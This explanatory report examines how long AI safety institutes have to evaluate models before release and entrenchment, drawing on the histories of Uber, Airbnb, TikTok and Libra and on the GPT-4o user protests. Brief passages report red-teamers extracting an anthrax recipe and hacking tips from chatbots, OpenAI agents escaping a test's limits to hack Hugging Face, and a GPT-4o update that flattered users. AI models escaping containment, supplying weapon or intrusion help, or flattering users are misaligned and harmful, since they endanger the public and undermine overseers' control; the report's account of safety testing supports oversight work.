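# Fast AI Deployment and the Time Safety Institutes Have to Evaluate Models

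## What do safety institutes do, and why does the timing of their tests matter?

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to get past the developer's safeguards. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. Britain and the United States founded the first two institutes in 2023. Ten countries besides Britain now have a similar body, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

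Testing takes time, and developers are in a hurry to release their models. An institute may finish testing a model after it has been released, when many people may already rely on it. How often this happens, and whether it matters, depends on what the institutes can do and how a model reaches the public.

### The British and American institutes

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the executives (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). He announced the institute in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government said it would do the testing itself because developers' safety research followed no common standard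 of quality, and because only a government could test for national security risks, which requires very sensitive knowledge.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff.

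AISI's work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The New York Times watched its red team, which simulates attacks on models, send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Other staff test what a model can do on its own, for example on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The institute passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Developers do not tell the institute how they train their models.

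The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and has had three names. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. President Trump later ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects inside NASA. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most writing about it still uses CAISI.

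The NIST center's work overlaps with AISI's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. In May 2026 it agreed to run pre-deployment evaluations with three more developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Cybersecurity Dive called this a significant reversal for an administration that had earlier scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. It also quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, who wanted the center to publish what it was testing for as well as which developers it was testing with.

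CAISI does this on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million, which is still less than a fifth of AISI's. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

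The center has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted a few days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST now fills in. By November, ABC News reported, the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular AI systems had ended. Later that month, the center asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which gives guidance on testing but does not replace test results. If an institute keeps its results private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the results came in time to change anything.

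Neither institute can demand a model or stop a release. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see a model before release. The committee counted ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Ministers once planned to close part of this gap in powers with a bill that, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body.

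That bill has not become law. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records an MP asking in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers. A minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. By October 2026 the government's tone was firmer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was still only advice, and AISI had just lost its early access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request.

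CAISI's legal position is much the same. It works through voluntary agreements, and a June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep them voluntary. Both institutes therefore have to persuade developers to act on their findings, which is easiest when doing so takes little effort or expense.

### From training to release

How easily a developer can fix a problem found in testing depends largely on how close the model is to release. Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints. An outside evaluator may receive a checkpoint that differs from the version finally released, so its results may not fully apply to the product. Before release, the developer can still retrain or abandon the model, which loses it money and time but doesn't affect customers.

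Internal use comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The developer can switch the model off but cannot undo what it has already done. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government about the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A test in the weeks before a launch would come too late to prevent this kind of harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on internal deployment as a separate gap.

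Many developers then give the model to selected customers. A planned expansion from a small group to wider ones is called staged access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to the first group because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, released findings six days after the announcement. A developer can reverse a limited release fairly easily because it has few users and knows who they are.

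General release makes the model available to any customer, usually through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Developers often publish a system card at the same time, which reports their tests and safeguards. Because the weights stay on its servers, the developer can still tighten a safeguard, remove a feature or withdraw the model. But other firms build products on the model and ordinary users come to depend on it, so withdrawing it hurts more people every month. The developer also cannot recall dangerous information that someone has already extracted.

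Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai did so with GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI has assessed that model. No one can undo such a release, because the developer doesn't control the copies other people have downloaded. People who run their own copies can also remove the safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore treats irreversible release as a separate problem that needs stronger safeguards.

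### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the general form of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change it easily but has little idea what harm it will do, which is a problem of information. By the time wide use makes the harm visible, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology and made it hard to change, which is a problem of power. Collingridge preferred to proceed in small steps and choose designs that are easy to alter, so that people could find mistakes early and correct them with little disruption. He did not conclude that society should forbid a technology until someone proves it safe.

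One obvious criticism of Collingridge's dilemma is that it contrasts early ignorance with late helplessness too starkly, when both are matters of degree. The historian Thomas Hughes, who wrote about the momentum of large technological systems, held that even a mature system can change direction if enough of its parts come under enough pressure. For example, the American car industry was among the most entrenched in 1970, yet over the next fifteen years oil prices, foreign competition and new federal rules pushed it to build smaller and cleaner cars. The change was slow and expensive. Collingridge's argument therefore shows that late control tends to be slower and more expensive, but how much more, and how soon, has to be settled case by case.

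### Three durations

For AI models the argument comes down to three lengths of time.

- *E* is the time an evaluation needs, from first access to a result that someone can act on.
- *W* is the evaluation window, the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release.
- *T* is the time from release until entrenchment, the point at which restricting the product has become politically or economically costly.

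Measured from first access, release comes at *W* and entrenchment at *W + T*. The thesis to be tested is that evaluation can easily steer a release only if its results arrive before entrenchment, that is, if *E < W + T*. If an evaluation takes six weeks and the window is two, the result arrives four weeks after launch. If entrenchment takes two years, the delay does little political damage, although users face the risk for those four weeks. If entrenchment takes three weeks, the result arrives a week too late. Narayan seems to have the later deadline in mind. He told Computer Weekly that the aim was to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used", which allows more time than fixing them before release.

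None of the three is a single number. AISI's red team broke a safeguard in six hours, but an uplift study can take weeks or months, because researchers may have to recruit people, train them and compare those who have the model with those who do not. Some harms appear only once millions of people use a product, so no window before release is long enough to find them. The six days between the Mythos announcement and AISI's findings measure neither *E* nor *W*, because both start at first access.

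*T* depends on the remedy. A developer can patch a safeguard years after launch, and few customers will object. Withdrawing the model can be harder, because by then it may have a constituency, meaning a group that benefits from the product and will act politically to keep it. For downloadable weights, *T* is effectively zero for a technical reason rather than a political one, and the condition becomes *E < W*.

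People who worry about fast deployment often don't separate the claim that evaluation windows are too short (*E > W*) from the claim that nobody can act on a late finding. Either can be true without the other. If windows are far too short but governments and developers can still fix or withdraw a model a month after launch, fast deployment does limited damage. Windows might also be long enough for most tests, yet a rare danger that surfaces later could be impossible to deal with because too many people depend on the product.

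The two claims also depend on different evidence. The evidence for the first is when evaluators got access and what they had to leave out, while the evidence for the second is what happened when someone tried to restrict a product that was already popular.

Short testing windows and dangers that appear after release need different remedies. A notice period gives testers time by requiring the developer to tell an authority about a release a set time in advance. A standstill goes further and forbids release until the period ends or the authority clears the model. Neither helps with a danger that appears a year after release. To limit that harm, a government needs the legal power to withdraw a model, or the developer needs to have kept the number of users small while testing continued, as staged access is meant to do. A government that lacks the power to refuse a release can receive a finding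 in time and still have to rely on the developer to act on it.

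## How did earlier technology firms grow too popular to ban?

Most of the evidence about restricting a popular product comes from American fights over ride-hailing and home rental in the 2010s. Uber and Airbnb started operating in cities whose laws seemed to forbid their services. By the time officials tried to enforce those laws, the companies had many thousands of customers who objected. Commentators began calling such companies "too big to ban", which was true in some places for some years.

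### Regulatory entrepreneurship

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) gave the strategy its name. A regulatory entrepreneur goes into a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Most corporate lobbying defends a business that is already legal, as when American carmakers fought fuel-efficiency rules for decades. Uber, however, needed taxi law to change or officials to stop enforcing it. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce a law is worth as much to the company as a repeal.

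The company usually starts without asking permission, relying on a favourable reading of the law. Uber ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, its first city, and paid its drivers' fines in Paris. New York's attorney general complained in a court filing that Lyft, Uber's main American rival, had "simply waltzed into New York and set up shop". New technology makes a favourable reading easier to defend, since a company can argue that the people who wrote the taxi code could not have anticipated an app.

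While lawyers argue, the company grows as fast as it can, at a loss if necessary. Uber at one point cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid drivers the difference itself. Discussing Airbnb, Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, explained that legislators need time to notice a new business, debate it, pass a law and enforce it, and that an internet company can establish itself in less time. In effect, Wong was betting that *T*, the time from release until entrenchment, would be shorter than the time a government needs to act.

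If officials do act, the company asks its customers to complain. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, who spent a weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In San Francisco in 2015, Airbnb spent $8.4 million to defeat Proposition F, a ballot measure that would have tightened the limits on short-term rentals, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. The measure lost by ten points.

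Barry and Pollman think this approach works best for a company that can add users quickly and cheaply, talks to them often, and knows where they live, so that each complaint reaches the right legislator. Affluent customers help because American policy tends to follow their preferences. People with sympathetic stories help too. Airbnb's advertisements in San Francisco, for example, featured a host who needed the money for a two-year-old's childcare. Start-ups also have an advantage, because their investors expect them to seek users before profits.

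Whether a company can grow too popular to ban depends as much on the law it is up against as on its business. A company can treat fines as a running cost, but its executives will not treat prison that way. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and payment start-ups there have been more careful. State and local laws are easier to change than national ones, and a company can choose where to fight them. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company launched in the suburbs and across the river in Washington state, and the mayor complained that it had "surrounded" the city. Judges are harder to sway than elected officials. Napster, a file-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both fought national copyright law in federal court, lost, and went bankrupt, though the makers of video recorders won a similar case in the Supreme Court.

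Barry and Pollman don't think the strategy is bad in itself. Some laws survive because they benefit a small group a great deal and harm everyone else a little, so only the small group lobbies. New York, for example, had about 12,000 taxi licences in the early 1940s and about 13,000 in 2015. Uber added almost 12,000 cars in its first four years there. A company can end such an arrangement by organising customers who would never have organised themselves, and its popularity is then reasonable evidence that the change is good.

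Popularity is much weaker evidence when the harm falls on people outside the place that makes the rules. Barry and Pollman imagine a town that relaxes its pollution rules for a river on which other towns depend. An AI model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's network would raise the same problem, because most people who enjoy using the model are not the people it endangers. Barry and Pollman have a similar doubt about products whose users cannot judge what they are giving up. A company can also improve one rule and worsen others. Uber brought competition to the taxi trade while pushing for less insurance and weaker background checks than regulators wanted.

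### Uber in New York

Uber began operating in New York in 2011. In June 2015 the city council took up a proposal, backed by Mayor Bill de Blasio, to limit the growth of for-hire fleets while the city studied their effect on traffic. The proposal would have capped the largest companies' growth at about 1% a year without taking any existing cars off the road.

Uber's campaign against the cap lasted about three weeks. On June 30 it offered free rides to passengers who would join a protest at City Hall. It ran television advertisements in which drivers described struggling to find work before Uber, and it told viewers that the mayor was putting taxi-industry donors ahead of 10,000 new jobs. In mid-July it added a "de Blasio" button to the app. Anyone who pressed it saw the 25-minute wait that Uber predicted under the cap, and then a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five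 days.

On July 22 the city dropped the cap, and Uber agreed to supply data for a traffic study. The city's study, published in January 2016, found that most of the congestion had other causes, such as construction and deliveries. That gave the mayor little reason to reopen a political fight he had already lost.

Three years later the council tried again and succeeded. The city's for-hire fleet had grown from about 63,000 vehicles to more than 100,000. The price of a taxi licence had collapsed, leaving many owner-drivers with debts they could not repay, and the suicides of several professional drivers had been in the news for months. In August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. It also told the city's taxi regulator to set minimum pay for app drivers. Uber again warned riders of longer waits and higher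 fares. The city renewed the limit a year later.

The drivers' position had changed most. In 2015 they were the public face of Uber's campaign, and the company could plausibly say that it shared their interests. By 2018 every additional car took fares from existing drivers, and groups that represented them supported the new rules.

A restriction that was politically too difficult for New York in 2015 had become feasible by 2018, although Uber had far more users by then. This complicates the idea of entrenchment, because it shows that restriction can still be possible after *T*. The three-year delay still mattered, because the city froze the fleet at its 2018 size and no one seriously proposed returning it to its 2015 size.

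### Austin and California

In December 2015 the city council in Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft objected that fingerprinting slowed recruitment, and they paid for a petition that forced a public vote on replacing the rule with a weaker one. They spent more than $8 million on the campaign, many times what their opponents had. In May 2016 they lost the vote, 56% to 44%, and both stopped operating in the city two days later.

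Austin kept its rule for about a year. In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that put ride-hailing under state control and overrode the city's fingerprint requirement. The governor signed it on May 29, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day. After losing among the voters who knew their product best, the companies had won over the legislature, mostly by conventional lobbying.

In California, Uber and Lyft won a public vote to keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. A state law that took effect in January 2020 had made this much harder. That August a judge ordered both companies to reclassify their drivers as employees. They threatened to suspend service, but an appeals court put the order on hold. They had also joined DoorDash and other delivery companies in sponsoring Proposition 22, which would keep app drivers as contractors while guaranteeing them some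 pay and health benefits. The companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, then a record for a California ballot measure, while opponents spent about $20 million. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024.

The companies heavily outspent their opponents in both places, so money alone does not explain why the results differed. One plausible explanation is that the two votes affected riders differently. In Austin, the companies asked riders to vote against fingerprint checks intended for the riders' own safety. In California, drivers would have received the benefits of employment, while riders would have paid for them in higher fares. The electorates also differed, as Austin voted in a low-turnout local election in May and California voted on the day of a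 presidential election.

### Two studies of American ride-hailing

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often the strategy works, because people write about the famous ones. Two studies have looked at ride-hailing nationwide.

In *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) found that 62 of 174 American cities that Uber entered between 2011 and 2015, or 36%, banned it shortly after it arrived. This count includes cities that claimed to allow ride-hailing but wrote rules so demanding that Uber or Lyft left. Speed alone didn't prevent a ban. A launch team typically needed about eight weeks to set up in a city, and Uber entered 90% of its markets within two years.

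The researchers attribute some cities' decisions to ban Uber, and others' decisions not to, to political competition, which they measured by the number of terms the mayor had won. A mayor who expects a close election has to consider what riders want, while one who wins easily can protect local taxi companies. For an average city, each additional term was associated with an increase of about 4.4 percentage points in the probability of a ban. Among otherwise similar cities, those with mayors who had won three or more terms were 19 points more likely to ban ride-hailing, though the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 40.

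The pattern was much weaker in large cities. For a mayor with four terms, the predicted chance of a ban was 46% in a smaller city and 11% in a larger one. Paik and colleagues suggest that a big city is more likely to contain experts and organised groups that will argue for riders, citing New York's 2015 petitions as an example. But long tenure is only a rough measure of weak competition, since some mayors keep winning because they are good at the job.

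The city bans often did not last. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) counts 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019, yet by 2019 ride-hailing was legal in 49 states. The companies had turned to state governments to overrule the cities, as they did in Texas. In 2016 Uber alone had 370 lobbyists in 44 states.

Wen and colleagues asked whether mobilising users helped bring this about. They followed all 50 states from 2012 to 2019, with one observation per state per year, or 400 in total. For each, they recorded whether the companies had asked users to petition the state government and what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for the companies. They then looked at when the state legalised ride-hailing and how strictly it protected riders. They measured strictness by counting how many of four rules the state imposed: extra insurance, fingerprint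 checks, a commercial licence for drivers, and yearly vehicle inspections by a third party.

| | Legalisation | Strictness of rider-protection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies mobilised users | More than four times as likely | More than 75% higher |
| Companies lobbied more heavily (by one standard deviation) | Almost 50% more likely | About 20% lower |

Mobilising users was therefore associated with both legalisation, which the companies wanted, and stricter rules, which they had fought. Wen and colleagues explain that riders shared the companies' interest in making the service legal but also wanted it to be safe. Once a campaign had drawn the attention of legislators and journalists, safety questions came up too. The link with stricter rules appeared only where the app let users write their own messages to legislators, which suggests that some people used the company's petition to ask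 for things the company opposed. The researchers never saw the messages, so this remains a guess. Uber may have drawn a similar conclusion, because its petitions peaked in 2015 and then declined while its lobbying continued to grow.

The numbers do not show that petitions caused either result. Companies probably turned to their users where they faced the most opposition, and those states might have passed strict rules anyway. To address this, Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where ride-hailing companies would mobilise, assuming the protests had no other connection with ride-hailing law. That assumption may not hold, since legislators suspicious of one platform may well be suspicious of another. The researchers acknowledge the problem and make no causal claim.

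Neither study directly tests whether a company becomes safer as it gains users. The city bans came soon after Uber arrived, when it had few local customers, and the state study records only whether a campaign took place. Wen and colleagues also counted signatures, using incomplete records, and found no relationship with either outcome. Both studies found that elections mattered. Long-serving mayors were freer to ban ride-hailing, and user campaigns had stronger effects, in both directions, in states with closely divided legislatures. Popularity seems to protect a company largely by making politicians worry about losing their seats.

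### Airbnb, TikTok and Libra

Airbnb had operated in New York for well over a decade when the city shut down most of its short-term business there. State law already barred most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless the host was present, but the city had struggled to catch offenders one by one. A law that the city began enforcing in September 2023 required hosts to register and barred platforms from processing payments for unregistered hosts. It also limited stays to two guests, with the host at home. Airbnb sued and lost. Within a few months, its short-term listings in the city had fallen by more than 80%, partly because many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or longer, which the law did not restrict.

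Most of Airbnb's guests in New York were visitors who couldn't vote there. Its hosts could vote, but they faced opposition from hotel owners, the hotel workers' union and tenant groups that blamed short-term rentals for high rents. Eight years earlier, the company had put its case to San Francisco's voters and won. In New York the city council decided the matter instead, and the registration system let the city enforce the rule without pursuing thousands of individual hosts.

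TikTok had about 170 million American users in March 2024, when a House committee considered a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The app showed users a message urging them to call their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. According to a BBC report quoted by Wen and colleagues, many callers had no clear idea whom they were calling or why. Some members of Congress thought the calls demonstrated the influence they were worried about. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on the day of the calls, the full House passed it 352 to 65 the following week, and President Biden signed a version of it in April.

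The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok went dark in the United States for less than a day. President Trump, who credited the app with helping him among young voters, then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended the reprieve several times. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that moved the American business into a joint venture, in which it kept a stake of just under 20%. TikTok's users had failed to stop the law, but they probably helped delay its enforcement by a year. Barry and Pollman say a regulatory entrepreneur values non-enforcement as much as repeal.

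Facebook's digital currency, Libra, never had any users. Facebook announced it in June 2019, with 27 partners and a launch planned for the following year. The chair of the House Financial Services Committee called for a halt the same day. By October the French finance minister had said he would not allow Libra in Europe, and Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe had withdrawn. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook would not launch it anywhere without the approval of American regulators. The project shrank, changed its name to Diem, and sold its assets in early 2022.

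Facebook had more than two billion users when it proposed Libra, far more than Uber or Airbnb. But none of those users had ever paid for anything with Libra, and they had little reason to call a legislator about it. A payments company also needs licences and willing banks before it can start, so Facebook couldn't launch first and argue with regulators later.

### When popularity protected a firm

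Users helped a company most when they already had something to lose and decision-makers needed their votes. Both conditions held in New York in 2015, in San Francisco and in California. Libra had no users who already had something to lose, and decision-makers in New York mostly did not need the votes of Airbnb's users. Users also had to want what the company wanted, which was less true of riders in Austin and of drivers in New York by 2018.

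TikTok is harder to explain this way. Its users wanted to keep the app, and many of them could vote. But members of Congress had received classified briefings about the risks of Chinese ownership, and the bill would ban the app only if its owner did not sell it. A member could support the bill and still tell constituents that they would keep TikTok. Similarly, New York's 2018 cap left every existing Uber on the road. Governments have found it easier to restrict a popular product when existing users can keep using it.

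It also mattered whether a firm could keep growing while regulators deliberated. Facebook held off launching Libra while regulators examined it, so the delay took away nothing the public was used to. Uber, however, kept adding cars while New York studied traffic. AI developers in Britain and the United States are closer to Uber's position, since neither country's safety institute can hold up a release.

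None of these companies became hard to restrict within weeks. Uber had been in New York for four years when it defeated the cap. Dozens of smaller cities banned it soon after it arrived, though states later overruled many of them. By that standard, a test result a month after launch would still be early, but AI products have gained users much faster than Uber did.

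## Have AI products built similar constituencies?

OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Its chatbot, ChatGPT, reached 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch in November 2022. This popularity has not made AI models very hard to restrict. The people and organisations that use them have done much less to defend them than Uber's riders did to defend Uber, and many voters use AI products but dislike the industry.

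Four groups might act as a constituency for AI: individual users, businesses that build on the models, government agencies that use them, and investors.

### Individual users

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million that August, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. By October it had more than 800 million. CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026. The September 2026 figure covers all of OpenAI's products, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but growth has clearly continued.

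A weekly user is not necessarily a supporter. The count includes both people who ask for a recipe once a week and people who run a business with the product. Most users also pay nothing. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers when it had 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Chatbot users can switch to another product within a minute, so they have less reason to fight a rule that affects only one. Ride-hailing users could not have avoided New York's proposed cap by changing apps, because it would have slowed all the large companies at once.

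### The GPT-4o protest

Users have fought hard for one AI model, GPT-4o, against OpenAI, the company that made it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default. Many people liked its warmth, although in April 2025 the company had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users with almost no notice.

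Thousands of complaints and petitions appeared within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described work that depended on it. Lai argues that the forced switch turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users thought.

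GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six more months. From September, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to a different model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that newer models now let users adjust their warmth and style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of about 800 million people, it is still around 800,000. The share was also higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

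The second protest was louder than the first. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. The Free Press Journal reported a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI still retired the model on February 13.

The amount of protest therefore doesn't explain why users won in August and lost in February. A more likely explanation is that most of them had moved to newer models by February, leaving a committed minority. That minority did not accept the replacements. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing equivalent existed, and only about 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are approximate because Wu used a language model to sort the posts and had not finished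 checking its accuracy.

The August 2025 reversal also had a safety drawback. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, and the protest kept the older model in service for another half-year. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators can control a model's behaviour only until attachment to the model has spread. The reversal supports this argument, but GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 suggests that regulators can regain that ability if enough users move to something else.

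Some protesters turned to public officials, though not on OpenAI's behalf. A case file by the #Keep4o Community (2026) describes a survey of 645 users that two researchers prepared for the justice departments of California and Delaware, the states whose attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The group wanted OpenAI to restore the model or sell access to it as an add-on. Rodriguez (2026), in *The One Man Who Can Fix This*, blamed the retirement on SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, though OpenAI had not cited it as a reason. She gave readers the governor's phone number and email address. Uber had used the same tactic in Virginia, but here a user organised the campaign herself.

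### One model or the whole category

The protesters wanted one particular model, but most other people kept using ChatGPT while OpenAI changed the models behind it. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, and ChatGPT's audience continued to grow. So a category of product can be entrenched even when each model in it is easy to replace.

Users' loyalty to a single model can still affect a company's plans. The #Keep4o Community says Anthropic kept its old Claude Opus 3 model available to subscribers and postponed the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because users asked it to. But Anthropic made both decisions itself, and a government with evidence that a model was dangerous would have a stronger reason to insist on withdrawing it.

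If a safety institute discovers a serious flaw a month after launch, the developer may be able to return users to the previous model, and most of them would lose little. *T* could be years for that remedy, but it has probably already passed for a rule that would take chatbots away from the public altogether.

Substitution works less well when customers are paying for the dangerous ability itself. A model that is very good at finding security flaws helps both criminals and the engineers who repair those flaws. The engineers would notice if a weaker model replaced it, and they might object for good reasons.

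### Businesses and government agencies

Changing models is harder for businesses than for individuals because businesses test and adjust their software around a particular model. More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models, according to CTV News, and business customers supplied over 40% of the company's revenue in early 2026. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through its API, which developers pay to use in their own products. It withdrew one API version four days later, Wu notes, but kept a fixed version from November 2024, so firms that had built on that version could carry on as before.

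In politics, businesses have mostly opposed general rules on AI. In 2024 Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, and more than a hundred founders objected to SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The letter may have contributed to that decision, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late.

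Airbus and BNP Paribas are mainly users of AI, so their letter is fairly good evidence of a constituency among business customers. But they wanted relief from paperwork and uncertainty about their own uses of AI. A company with those complaints might not mind if a government made OpenAI wait three weeks before releasing its next model.

Government agencies have become customers too. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to American federal agencies for $1. This was a sensible way to win future contracts, and it also encouraged officials to build their work around the products. Agencies seldom campaign in public, but they can tell ministers privately that a restriction would disrupt their work, so their influence is hard to measure.

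One dispute gives some indication of how much agencies depend on a particular supplier. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic fought the order in court. The Defense Department got six months to phase the models out, which suggests that it could not switch immediately. Several civilian departments moved to rival products, so they depended more on having a capable model than on having Anthropic's.

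### Investors and the 2026 elections

Investors have been the most politically active of the four groups, and they have a great deal at stake. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed in June, puts AI at more than a third of the value of the American stock market. This figure comes from a plaintiff and depends on which companies count as AI companies. But a large fall in AI companies' shares would also hurt people who own them through a pension and don't think of themselves as AI investors.

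The value of shares in OpenAI or Google depends on continued growth, not on the survival of any one model, so investors have reason to oppose rules that slow every release. In August 2025 several of them helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

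A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to an affiliated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favoured faster development had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The AI industry has therefore funded both sides of the debate over its regulation, whereas Uber and Lyft usually lobbied on the same side.

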